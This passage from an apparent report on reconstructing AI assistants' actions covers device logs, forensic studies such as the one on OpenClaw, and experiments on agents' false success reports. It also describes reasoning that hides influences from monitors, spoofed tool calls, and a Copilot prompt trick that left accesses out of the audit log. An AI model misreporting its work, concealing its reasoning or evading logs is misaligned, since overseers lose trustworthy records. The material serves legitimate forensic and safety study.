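The published interface has since grown. The Android Developers documentation for version 37.2 describes a screen that lists all "interactors" and lets the user manage which apps those interactors can access. This helps prevent trouble, but it doesn't record what an assistant did. The documentation also doesn't show whether the promised 24-hour view has reached ordinary phones, so users have to check their own settings for it.

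If the view arrives in the promised form, it will show less than the database may hold. A user who looks on the third day will see nothing about the clinic, even if the database will keep the row for days or weeks more. An empty screen after 24 hours is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant did not act. Android's existing Privacy Dashboard, which shows when apps used permissions such as location, once had a similarly short window, but Android Authority reported that Google had extended it to seven days.

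The settings screen might also be less specific than the rows. Android 17 has a configurable list of system apps to be grouped as "Device assistance". If the screen shows only the group, a user could learn that one of these system apps opened the clinic's app, but not which one.

### The conflict between privacy and retention

The August beta also had a log of data leaving Private Compute Core, an isolated area of Android where on-device AI can process sensitive data. Users can choose "Limited" logging, which keeps entries for up to three days, or "Detailed" logging, which keeps them for up to 12 hours. Each has a cap of 100 MB.

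The 100 MB cap could shorten those periods. Limited logging reaches the cap before its three days are up if the phone writes more than about 1.4 MB an hour, and Detailed logging reaches it before its 12 hours are up if the phone writes more than about 8.3 MB an hour. With Detailed logging, a user who wants to know what left the phone at 10:02 a.m. has to look by 10:02 p.m. at the latest.

There are good reasons to keep such a log only briefly. A record of what left a protected area may contain private information, or at least reveal what the user was doing. If the log keeps a message for a month, anyone who gets into the phone that month can read it, including a thief, an abusive partner or an investigator with a warrant. Even the sparse AppFunctions history could reveal that someone used an app for a fertility clinic or a debt adviser. Other people's information is at risk too. A receptionist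 who speaks to a patient's assistant hasn't agreed to have their words kept on the patient's phone.

The argument against short retention is that people often discover mistakes late. If an assistant moves an appointment on Monday, the patient might not find out until they arrive the following week. By then, both kinds of Private Compute Core log would have expired, with the most informative entries disappearing first. Short retention also favours anyone with something to hide, since they only have to wait for the logs to expire.

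The two sides are partly arguing about different data. Most of the privacy risk comes from content, such as the text of a message, while many disputes could be settled with only a record of the assistant, the app, the function, the time and the outcome. A phone could delete the content within hours and keep the other fields for a month. At 200 bytes a row and 200 actions a day, 30 days of entries would take only about 1.2 MB of storage. Android's access history is already close to this design, but it lacks the function and the outcome, the two fields that would help most.

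This wouldn't remove the conflict entirely, because "Booked an appointment" listed for a fertility clinic's app is sensitive even without the date. Letting users save the relevant entries as soon as they suspect a problem would help, since they wouldn't have to choose a long retention period for everything in advance.

### Windows and separate accounts for agents

In late 2025, Microsoft began previewing a different approach to attribution, a Windows feature that gives an AI agent its own workspace and an account on the PC separate from the user's. Microsoft also uses the term Agent ID for an identity that belongs to an agent instead of a person.

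Windows runs every program under an account, and its security log can record that account. Programs that an agent opens from its own account also run under that account, so an examiner who finds that the account deleted a file can attribute the deletion to the agent's session. Android's screen automation doesn't allow this kind of attribution, because the automated app keeps the same identity whether a person or an agent taps the screen.

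A separate operating system account distinguishes an assistant's actions from the user's only while the assistant works through that account. If the assistant signs in to a website with the user's password, the website will attribute its actions to the user. If it runs as an ordinary program or browser extension in the user's own account, the operating system will record its actions under that account. Even a correct account name doesn't establish whether the user asked for the action.

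Windows records many kinds of detailed events, including access to individual files, only if an administrator has turned on auditing for them. An administrator can also clear the security log, although Windows then adds an entry recording that it was cleared.

Under Microsoft's published principles for agents, people should be able to tell an agent's actions from the user's, and Windows should be able to verify the agent's activity with a tamper-evident audit log. People can try the separate agent accounts, but the audit log is a stated goal, and a particular PC may not keep one. Someone investigating an agent on Windows should therefore start with the entries that exist under the agent's account.

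### Apple's report and Gemini's account history

Apple lets users export a report on Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The report is mainly a privacy tool for checking what a device sent to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for larger AI requests. Users can set it to cover the past 15 minutes or seven days, or turn it off.

The report can help show that the device sent a request to a model at a certain time. It doesn't list what happened afterwards in other apps, so a request about an appointment would be consistent with a successful call to the clinic, a failed call or no call. Unlike a settings screen, the exported file lets the user keep the record after the original entries expire, though the other party might reasonably ask whether the user has edited it.

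Google keeps Gemini's activity history for longer, and stores it in the user's Google account, not on the phone. The history includes the user's prompts and Gemini's replies. As of 2025, Google deleted this activity after 18 months by default, but users could change the period to three or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. If they turned the history off, Google still kept conversations for up to 72 hours. Users could also delete individual conversations.

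The account history may be the best available record of why an assistant acted. The Android history can contain only the label "user query", but the account history can show that the user typed "sort out my appointments this week". It is also likely to outlast everything on the phone. It is much weaker evidence of whether the assistant acted, because Gemini's reply that it rang the clinic is the claim in dispute. Together, the two histories could connect an instruction at 10:01 to a request to the clinic's app at 10:02, but neither would show whether the appointment was moved.

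| Recorder | Fields | Retention | Who or what can delete entries | Does it distinguish user from assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android's AppFunctions access history (development code) | Assistant, target app, interaction type, link, thread, time, duration | 30 days according to MingWei, seven according to utzcoz | Daily clean-up, authorised system software, and probably removal of either app | Yes, by the assistant's app identity |
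| Android's screen automation | Apps under automation now | Current session, in the code utzcoz analysed | Disappears when the session ends | Only during the session |
| Android's promised assistant view | Active assistants and the apps they used | Shows 24 hours | Depends on the history behind it | Yes, but it may group system apps |
| Private Compute Core log (beta) | Data leaving the isolated area | Limited: three days. Detailed: 12 hours. 100 MB each | Automatic expiry | It records data leaving, not who acted |
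| Windows agent account (preview) | Whatever Windows logs under that account | Depends on the log's settings | An administrator | Yes, if the agent stays in its own account |
| Apple Intelligence report | Requests sent to Apple's servers | 15 minutes or seven days | Automatic expiry, though an exported copy remains | It lists requests, not actions in apps |
| Gemini account history | Prompts and replies | 18 months by default in 2025 | The user, or automatic deletion | Yes for messages, but not reliably for actions |

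## Laboratory examinations of the traces an assistant leaves

In the laboratory, examiners use differential forensic analysis to find out what a program stores. They copy the whole disk, perform one known action, copy the disk again, and attribute any differences between the copies to that action.

Gruber and Hilgert used it to examine OpenClaw, in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

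### Comparing a disk before and after

The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to see where data might end up. They then tested version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. It ran Debian 13, a version of Linux, because people often run OpenClaw on rented Linux servers. They saved the state of the machine after each action, which included installing the assistant, setting it up, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it delegate subtasks.

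In their notation, action σᵢ takes the machine from state qᵢ to state qᵢ₊₁, and δᵢ is the difference between the two disk images. A script lists the files in δᵢ that were added, deleted, renamed, modified or given new timestamps.

The difference also includes changes unrelated to the action, because a computer writes to its disk even when nobody is using it. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out this background activity, then opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had sent. Finding a message in a file clearly connects the two, whereas a change just after the message was sent might be a coincidence.

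### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

Almost all of OpenClaw's data is in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The runtime logs are in a separate folder for temporary files.

| Trace | Contents | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the provider released | What the assistant did, and in what order |
| Session index | The transcript file for each conversation, the model, the messaging channel | Which transcript to open |
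| Settings and their backups | Model, permissions and channels, now and earlier | What the assistant could do at the time |
| Memory and persona files | Facts about the user, standing instructions | What the assistant knew |
| Scheduled tasks and their run history | Planned actions, run times and outcomes | Which actions had no request just before them |
| Subtask registry | Delegated tasks with start and end times | Whether the assistant delegated work |
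| Runtime logs | Software events, including the start and end of tool calls | Whether a second record matches the transcript |

The session transcripts are the most useful of these, and they survive an ordinary deletion. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript file, adding the word "deleted" and a timestamp. An examiner who lists the folder rather than relying on the index will find the whole conversation and the time of its deletion.

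### From a request to its result

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw, through the messaging app Telegram, to email the clinic and ask for a Thursday appointment. The values below are invented, but Gruber and Hilgert found the fields in transcripts.

| Time | Entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:40 | User message | The request, with the sender's Telegram name and user ID |
| 10:01:44 | Reasoning | "The user wants a different day. I can email the clinic." |
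| 10:01:44 | Tool call | Identifier call_7, the command-running tool, and a command that sends the email |
| 10:01:47 | Tool result | Identifier call_7, no error, exit code 0, 2,300 milliseconds |
| 10:01:49 | Assistant's reply | "I've emailed the clinic." |

An examiner would start with the tool call. Its arguments contain the exact command, including the address and the text the assistant tried to send. The result has the same identifier, call_7, so the examiner can match it to the call. Each entry also contains its own identifier and its parent entry's, so the examiner can trace the email back to the request without relying on timestamps.

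An exit code of 0 normally means that a command finished without reporting an error, but it doesn't show that the email reached the clinic. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes a common format for session logs, also pairs calls with results through a shared identifier, and acknowledges that even a full log of a session doesn't establish the outcome. To establish the outcome, the examiner would need the clinic's mailbox or appointment book.

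The user would have seen less than the examiner. With some models, including Google's Gemini, OpenClaw sends the user only the final text, without the reasoning or tool details. If the email had failed and the assistant had still replied "I've emailed the clinic", the error would be in the transcript but not in the user's chat.

### What goes missing

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old only when its logging starts up or when someone changes the logging settings. On a machine that has run for weeks without a restart, older logs may still be there, and restarting the assistant could destroy them. Many Linux systems also empty the temporary folder when they restart. An examiner should copy the logs before restarting the assistant or the machine.

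Records of delegated work can disappear even sooner. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw removes a subtask from the registry as soon as the subtask finishes, or keeps it for a limited time, by default 60 minutes from its creation. The subtask's transcript often survives, and the main transcript contains the tool call that started the subtask. But the subtask's transcript shows the main assistant's instructions as messages from the "user", so someone who read only that file could blame a person for a request that the assistant wrote.

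OpenClaw never stores the full text it gives the model, which it assembles before each response from the conversation, standing instructions, memory files and available tools. An examiner can recover part of that text from the transcript, which contains whatever the assistant read or changed with its file tools, but not changes the user made in a text editor. For example, a memory file might have had the wrong address for the clinic on Monday, when the assistant sent the email, and the user might have corrected it by hand on Wednesday. An examiner who reads the file on Friday finds only the right address and can't see why the assistant used the wrong one.

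OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider releases. For some models that is the full text, but for current Claude and Gemini models it is a summary, plus encrypted data that the examiner can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but even the full text of a model's reasoning may not be a truthful account of why it acted.

### When the log and the transcript disagree

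The runtime log also contains the identifier of each tool call. If call_7 is in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript to hide the email. Gruber and Hilgert treat this mismatch as a possible sign of tampering and published a tool that checks for it.

If a call is in the log but not in the transcript, an examiner should first rule out innocent explanations. The call may be in another file, since scheduled tasks and subtasks can have their own transcripts. If the user deleted the conversation, its transcript may still exist under a new name. A crash might also have stopped OpenClaw after it wrote to the log but before it saved the transcript. A call that is in the transcript but not in the log is unremarkable once the log has expired.

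A matching log and transcript are also weaker evidence than two independent records. Both are ordinary text files on the same machine, and OpenClaw can edit files and run commands. Unless its permissions prevent it, the assistant could in principle remove the same call from both. Comparing the files is a good way to detect an edit made to only one of them, provided the examiner does so before the log expires.

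### Identical requests, different traces

Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time, even after fixing every condition they could control. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of things to check periodically. They say this happens because the model's choices are partly random, its input changes as memory and other files change, and outside services don't always return the same response. The settings files, stored credentials and folder layout were the same from run to run, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the assistant's notes to itself varied.

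A missing trace is weaker evidence when an assistant can store a reminder in more than one place. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenClaw uses a scheduled task for 70% of reminders and a file for the other 30%. If an examiner checks only the scheduled tasks, finding nothing is about 3.3 times as probable if the assistant set no reminder as if it set one (1 / 0.3). If the examiner checks both places, and together they preserve 98% of reminders, the ratio rises to 50 (1 / 0.02). The transcript is a better place to start because it should contain a tool call whichever method the assistant used.

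Examiners also have to run more tests on an assistant than on ordinary software, where a few runs are usually enough to find where an action leaves its trace. If an assistant uses an unusual method 5% of the time, an examiner who repeats the request ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰). The examiner would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Earlier assistants and chat apps

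Forensic studies of other AI software have recovered far more about conversations than about actions. Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis examined the ChatGPT mobile app in 2024. Gruber and Hilgert, who compare that study with their own results, report that the earlier team found conversations in a database on Android and in text files on iPhones, along with voice recordings, uploaded files and account details. The team found no reasoning and almost no separate traces of actions. This is to be expected, since the version they examined could generate images but couldn't operate other software.

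The results for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for making several AI agents work together, are more surprising, because its agents do carry out tasks. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine, including writing a program to count prime numbers. They recorded the network traffic and saved the disk and memory straight after each task. The disk showed when AutoGen was installed. The traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but the contents were encrypted. Parts of the model's responses were still in memory after some tasks but not others.

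AutoGen once had a logging function that would have preserved much more, but its developers had deprecated it by the version in the study. Walker and colleagues also could not determine whether the traces show which prompts came from a person and which came from an agent. The person's first prompt was in the script that started the task, and after that an agent designed to stand in for the user took over.

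Gruber and Hilgert point out that the AutoGen study didn't look for reasoning or for structured records of actions. That is partly why it found none, so an examiner shouldn't cite it as proof that AutoGen doesn't leave such traces.

Earlier research examined voice assistants. Chung, Park and Lee studied Amazon's Alexa in 2017, and Crasselt and Pugliese traced data from an Echo Show 15 smart display into Amazon's cloud in 2024. Gruber and Hilgert regard those assistants as much more limited than OpenClaw, which can carry out multi-step tasks and has wide access to its user's data.

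The closest recent work on phones is about AI companions, which talk to their users but don't act for them. *Ex Machina* (Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues, 2026) examined six companion apps on a simulated Pixel 8. Four stored their conversations on the phone in readable form. The other two, Character.AI and Kindroid, kept them on servers, but the researchers retrieved them with login tokens found on the phone.

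They then deleted messages, conversations or accounts, depending on what each app allowed:

- Replika wiped its main database when they deleted the account, but its crash-reporting logs still contained the full conversations.
- Linky.AI only started a new conversation and left the old one in place.
- Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI removed the entries from their database, but copies survived in the file where the database first writes its changes.
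- Kindroid's conversations were no longer accessible after they deleted the account.
- Character.AI's servers no longer returned the deleted messages, though the researchers couldn't check the company's backups.

An empty conversation list on a phone is weak evidence that no conversation took place, at least until someone has searched the leftover files. It may be stronger evidence if the app deletes properly, but then the examiner has to explain why the conversation wasn't deleted.

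Some assistants run entirely on the user's own device, so there may be no provider's record to consult. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) applied the same before-and-after imaging to software that runs language models on Windows and Linux computers, and also captured memory, since prompts may never be written to disk. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, examined memory on phones because deleting a chat in such apps also clears its logs from storage.

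None of these studies covered an assistant that places calls from a phone, so an examiner would have to run a new experiment for Google's Call for Me.

### Was anyone handling the phone?

When the call log doesn't show whether the user or the assistant dialled, data from the phone's movement sensors might help a little. In *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) used such data to estimate what a phone's owner was doing. The Netherlands Forensic Institute, where some of the researchers work, extracted the data.

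Fourteen people each carried four iPhones while performing 19 activities, such as walking, cycling, climbing stairs, punching a bag and riding a tram. The phones were in a pocket, a backpack or the hand. The researchers extracted two databases in which iPhones store processed movement data, such as step counts, and divided the data into one-minute intervals. They trained a model to produce a likelihood ratio for any two activities, for example how much more probable the data would be if the owner was cycling than if they were sitting.

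The 19 activities make 171 pairs, and the method produced useful ratios for 167 of them. It failed for train and tram, for going up and down in a lift, for punching and kicking, and for punching and dragging a heavy object. The researchers scored each pair on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always answering that the evidence is neutral. They counted any score below 1 as useful, which is a low bar, and the average was about 0.5. When the model had to choose among all 19 activities at once, it scored 0.96, barely better than always giving the neutral answer.

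McCarthy and colleagues also used missing readings. An iPhone records floors climbed only when it detects a change of floor, so they marked a minute without such a reading as missing rather than zero. A missing reading can still make driving more probable and climbing stairs less probable. The same reasoning applies to a missing call.

Suppose the sensors show that the owner was cycling at 10:02. If, to use made-up figures, owners are cycling during 1% of the calls they dial by hand and 10% of the calls the assistant dials, the sensor data favour the assistant by 10 to 1, before allowing for classification errors. If the owner was sitting down, the data would hardly help, since people sit both when they dial and when they let an assistant do it. Someone on a bicycle can still tell the assistant to call, so the data wouldn't show that it acted without being asked.

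The study didn't test assistants, or anyone dialling, typing or holding a phone to their ear. It also classified the person's activity, not the phone's location, so "walking" could mean a phone in the hand or in a backpack. Dialling takes a few seconds and could easily be missed in a one-minute interval. A record of when someone unlocked or touched the screen would be more direct evidence that they handled the phone.

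### Applying laboratory results to a real device

Gruber and Hilgert argue that their list of traces is useful outside the laboratory, since an examiner who knows where OpenClaw keeps its transcripts can open them on someone else's machine. They are right about traces that are present, but the results are harder to apply to missing traces, because laboratory conditions affect how often a trace survives.

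The results come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. OpenClaw's code changed quickly during the study, and an update can remove a whole class of records, as happened with AutoGen. The study also left out memory, network traffic and companion devices. It didn't measure how long traces last, so it can't show whether a trace missing from a machine used for months would normally have survived. Changing the device had less effect on results from sensor data. When McCarthy and colleagues tested their method on an iPhone model it hadn't been trained on, the average score got worse by only 0.04.

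A second difficulty is that laboratory examiners start with a known action and look for its traces, while an investigator starts with traces and has to work out the action. The list shows that setting a reminder can add a line to OpenClaw's file of periodic checks, but not how often such a line has another cause, such as the user typing it in. To measure that, someone would have to test the alternative causes in the same way.

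The method also requires a machine that the examiner can copy freely, which is possible with a virtual machine but often not with a phone. *MoLIFE* (2026), a study of methods for examining phones, explains that Android phones lock their startup software by default, and that making a full copy usually requires unlocking or bypassing that software and gaining administrator access. Those steps can change timestamps or even reset the phone. Less invasive methods leave the evidence intact but can't reach deleted, encrypted or low-level data. Comeaux and colleagues avoided the problem by using a simulated phone they already had full access to.

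If the assistant runs on a company's servers, an outside examiner can't image the relevant disk. They can run known requests and compare them with the records the company lets users export, but they can't see data on the servers that the export leaves out.

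## Experiments comparing assistants' own accounts with the records

If the phone, the operating system and the assistant's software all lack an entry for the disputed call to the clinic, the user can still ask the assistant whether it made the call. The assistant will probably answer confidently, but the answer's value as evidence depends on how often such answers are wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this by comparing assistants' reports with what their tools did.

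### How an assistant can report an action it never took

A language model generates both tool calls and messages to the user as text, one small piece at a time. Other software carries out the tool call, while the message only appears on the user's screen, and nothing forces the two to match. When someone has asked for a call to the clinic, "I've called the clinic" is a likely reply, and the model can write it whether or not any software placed the call.

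In the simplest cases, the assistant took no action. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer still asserts an action or result that required a tool.

Other false reports follow a lot of real activity. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session of only reading files and searching the text of the tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the last command in its log only checks what has changed.

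An assistant acting on a false belief can also create records that seem to support it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told the user a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation, and added both flights to the user's calendar. The user might have taken the calendar entries as proof of the booking, but they came from the same unsupported belief as the message.

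An assistant can accurately report an action but wrongly claim that it worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed a program's database setup and told the developer that the missing tables would now exist. The agent had edited the code, but the setup routine discarded every database command because each began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. A record of the edit would have confirmed that the agent changed the code, but not that the change fixed the problem.

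### How often the reports are false

In April 2025 Transluce, an AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. An early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running code without a tool for doing so. According to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

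Smyth and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on tasks that were possible. In each of the five tasks, the agent had to review a set of files, for example to check mathematical proofs or look for security flaws in a billing service. They ran each task 20 times per model, except for the three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

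Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, 27.5% ended without mentioning the gap, and 19.6% ended with an admission. The share that ended misleadingly, with either a false claim or no mention of the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The three GPT-5.6 models were released after OpenAI changed its training, but their final reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

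Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%.

These rates probably overstate the risk for a single phone call. A claim to have reviewed every file covers many actions, any of which the agent might have skipped. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

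*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied tasks closer to an assistant's errands. Agents handled requests, such as refunds and flight changes, from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program then compared the final state of the system with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by models from eight families, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent claimed success in its closing message. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

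But a user who has just read "your appointment has been moved" doesn't know whether the run failed. They need to know how many claims of success are false. Advani's counts give an estimate, if we assume that every successful run also ended with a claim of success:

| Setting | Successful runs | Failed runs that claimed success | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | About 177 | 11% |
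| Retail | 3,134 | About 424 | 12% |
| Telecoms | 3,608 | 15 | 0.4% |
| All | 8,146 | 616 | 7% |

For the airline and the retailer, this is close to the "right nine times in ten" from the clinic call example. With those starting odds, if a good call log has no entry for a call, the assistant quite likely never made it.

The telecoms figure is much lower, possibly because the simulated customer there could check the system's state independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one setting was of this kind and it produced only 15 false claims.

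The estimate has weaknesses. Advani identified claims of success by searching the closing messages for set phrases, though a hand check of 200 failures matched 91.5% of the labels. A run can also fail even though the claimed action took place. An agent that refunded the wrong amount and announced the refund would be counted the same as one that announced a refund it never made.

Advani's second experiment used agents' entries in a database, so it didn't depend on wording. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps, agents could end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to the database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent had written one or the other, it had written "success". The models were old (GPT-4o was among them), and the sample left out agent designs that always write "success". Still, the result is a useful warning to anyone reading logs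 that a status field filled in by the model contains only the model's claim about the outcome.

The best figure for real use comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the records of the work before each report. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. A report can contain many claims, so this doesn't mean that 37% of claims were unfaithful. They also counted claims as unfaithful if they went further than the evidence, and some of those may have been true.

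*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' own reports of failures, 679 of which involve an agent misrepresenting what it did.

The newest models may be more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention it. These ratios can't supply starting odds without the underlying rates. Even the rates wouldn't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty.

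None of these experiments tested phone calls. To test a particular assistant, someone could ask it to call a phone they control, make some of the calls impossible to complete, and count how often it reports those calls as successful.

### What the model's reasoning can show

Some transcripts also preserve the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it acts or answers. It is worth treating separately from the assistant's report because it may contain a motive recorded nowhere else.

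Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint. They find the cases where the hint changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that models could use a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

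OpenAI used the same idea, along with other tests, to examine GPT-6 Astra. A second model, called a monitor, reads Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. It then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected Astra's answer, which steps Astra used to solve a maths problem, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then checks the monitor's answers against the truth.

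Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two groups of tasks. In those tasks, the planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

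In coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of organising code, while Sol said more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof that Astra was hiding anything, but an investigator who had only Astra's reasoning could easily think the workaround was more innocent than it was.

OpenAI announced the decline when it released the model on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall, and that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. However, the hint tests also showed a decline without that instruction.

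OpenAI measured how well models control their written reasoning by giving them ordinary questions plus an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Written reasoning can therefore be unrelated to the question, at least when the question is easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

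A reason that appears in the text is still some evidence of why the model acted. If the model wrote "the user wants a different day, so I'll ring the clinic" just before it dialled, it had taken note of the request, which makes the request more likely to have caused the call.

A reason that doesn't appear is much weaker evidence. Suppose a certain kind of influence appears in a model's reasoning in 30% of the cases where it matters, and never otherwise. Its absence is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the influence played no part as if it did (1 / 0.7). An instruction hidden in a web page, for example, could have prompted the call without appearing in the reasoning. The rest of the transcript is a better place to look, because it should contain the page the model read.

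The model's reasoning can't establish that the call took place. What the model writes before a tool call is a plan, and what it writes afterwards is its interpretation of the result, which may be wrong. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success, argued in its reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking the state of the system, and then told the customer that it had worked. Its reasoning in the false-success runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models, so longer reasoning didn't indicate more care. An investigator needs the tool result as evidence of the action itself, since that normally comes from other software and not from the model.

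### What happens when the assistant can read its own log

These experiments may be unfair to the assistant, which might report accurately if it could consult a log of what it did. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) provides some support for this. When their tools failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response stated that it had failed, they reported the failure honestly. Adding a sentence to the prompt, which named a failure state, cut the dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

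Recent models can also check a report against a log reasonably well when that is their only task. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the records, looking for kinds of false claim the team had already identified. On 419 reports, it scored about 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. Astra scored about 13 points lower when the team just asked it to find unfaithful claims.

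Earlier models were far worse at a similar task. Advani gave five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the records of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Given one real success and one false one, the best model would have rated the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to judge that an agent had succeeded if it sounded confident.

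Giving an assistant the log doesn't guarantee an accurate report. The agents in Smyth and colleagues' experiment already had their own tool records when they wrote their misleading reports. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested the effect of the log more directly. They took cases where an agent had acted without permission and only asked for it afterwards, and inserted the true activity log just before the agent's report. False reports fell only from 80% to 71%. That situation is unusual, and the models were ones that anyone can download and run, so the figures may not apply to a commercial assistant reporting an ordinary errand.

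Even an assistant that read its log perfectly could report only what the log contains. Before measuring how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues studied 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. They couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the state of the work, and an agent reading the same records would have had the same problem.

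The log may also contain false entries. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. An assistant that relied on such a transcript could repeat the false entries as fact.

A phone's call log doesn't record calls made from a provider's server. Suppose the server rang a clinic, and the user asks the assistant to check the log. The assistant finds no entry and answers that it made no call. Neither the empty log nor a denial based only on it is evidence against the call, though to the user they may look like two pieces of evidence.

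## Gaps found in the logs of assistants in use

Companies that give their staff an AI assistant rely on the product's audit log to find out later what the assistant opened or changed, and for whom, so an incomplete log can mislead them. Since 2024, researchers and customers have found several such logs that left out entries they were supposed to contain.

### The Copilot audit log flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search and summarise a company's documents, emails and chats. When an employee asks it to summarise a file, the company's audit log should record the employee, the time and the file. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was trying to trigger these log entries to test a feature he was developing, and noticed that some never appeared.

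In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman reports that the log recorded the access when he asked Copilot to summarize a file. If he also asked it to leave out the link to the file, he still got the summary, but the log was empty. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. He says it could also happen by accident, though he had no screenshot of that because Copilot had removed the old chat from his history.

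Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by July 10, and on August 2 Microsoft told him it would release a full fix on August 17.

He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year before. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) traces the disclosure to Bargury's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Windows Central's *A former security architect demonstrates 15 different ways to break Copilot* (2024) reported at the time that an attacker could tell Copilot to leave out references to the files it used. The article didn't mention the audit log, so a company that read it wouldn't have known its records might be wrong.

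Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues them when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. But as heise online notes, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't have to act. When Korman pointed to the published policy, Microsoft told him it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical". On August 14 it said it had no plans to tell customers.

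Microsoft's statements here all come from Korman's post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also relies only on that post and describes the flaw as alleged.

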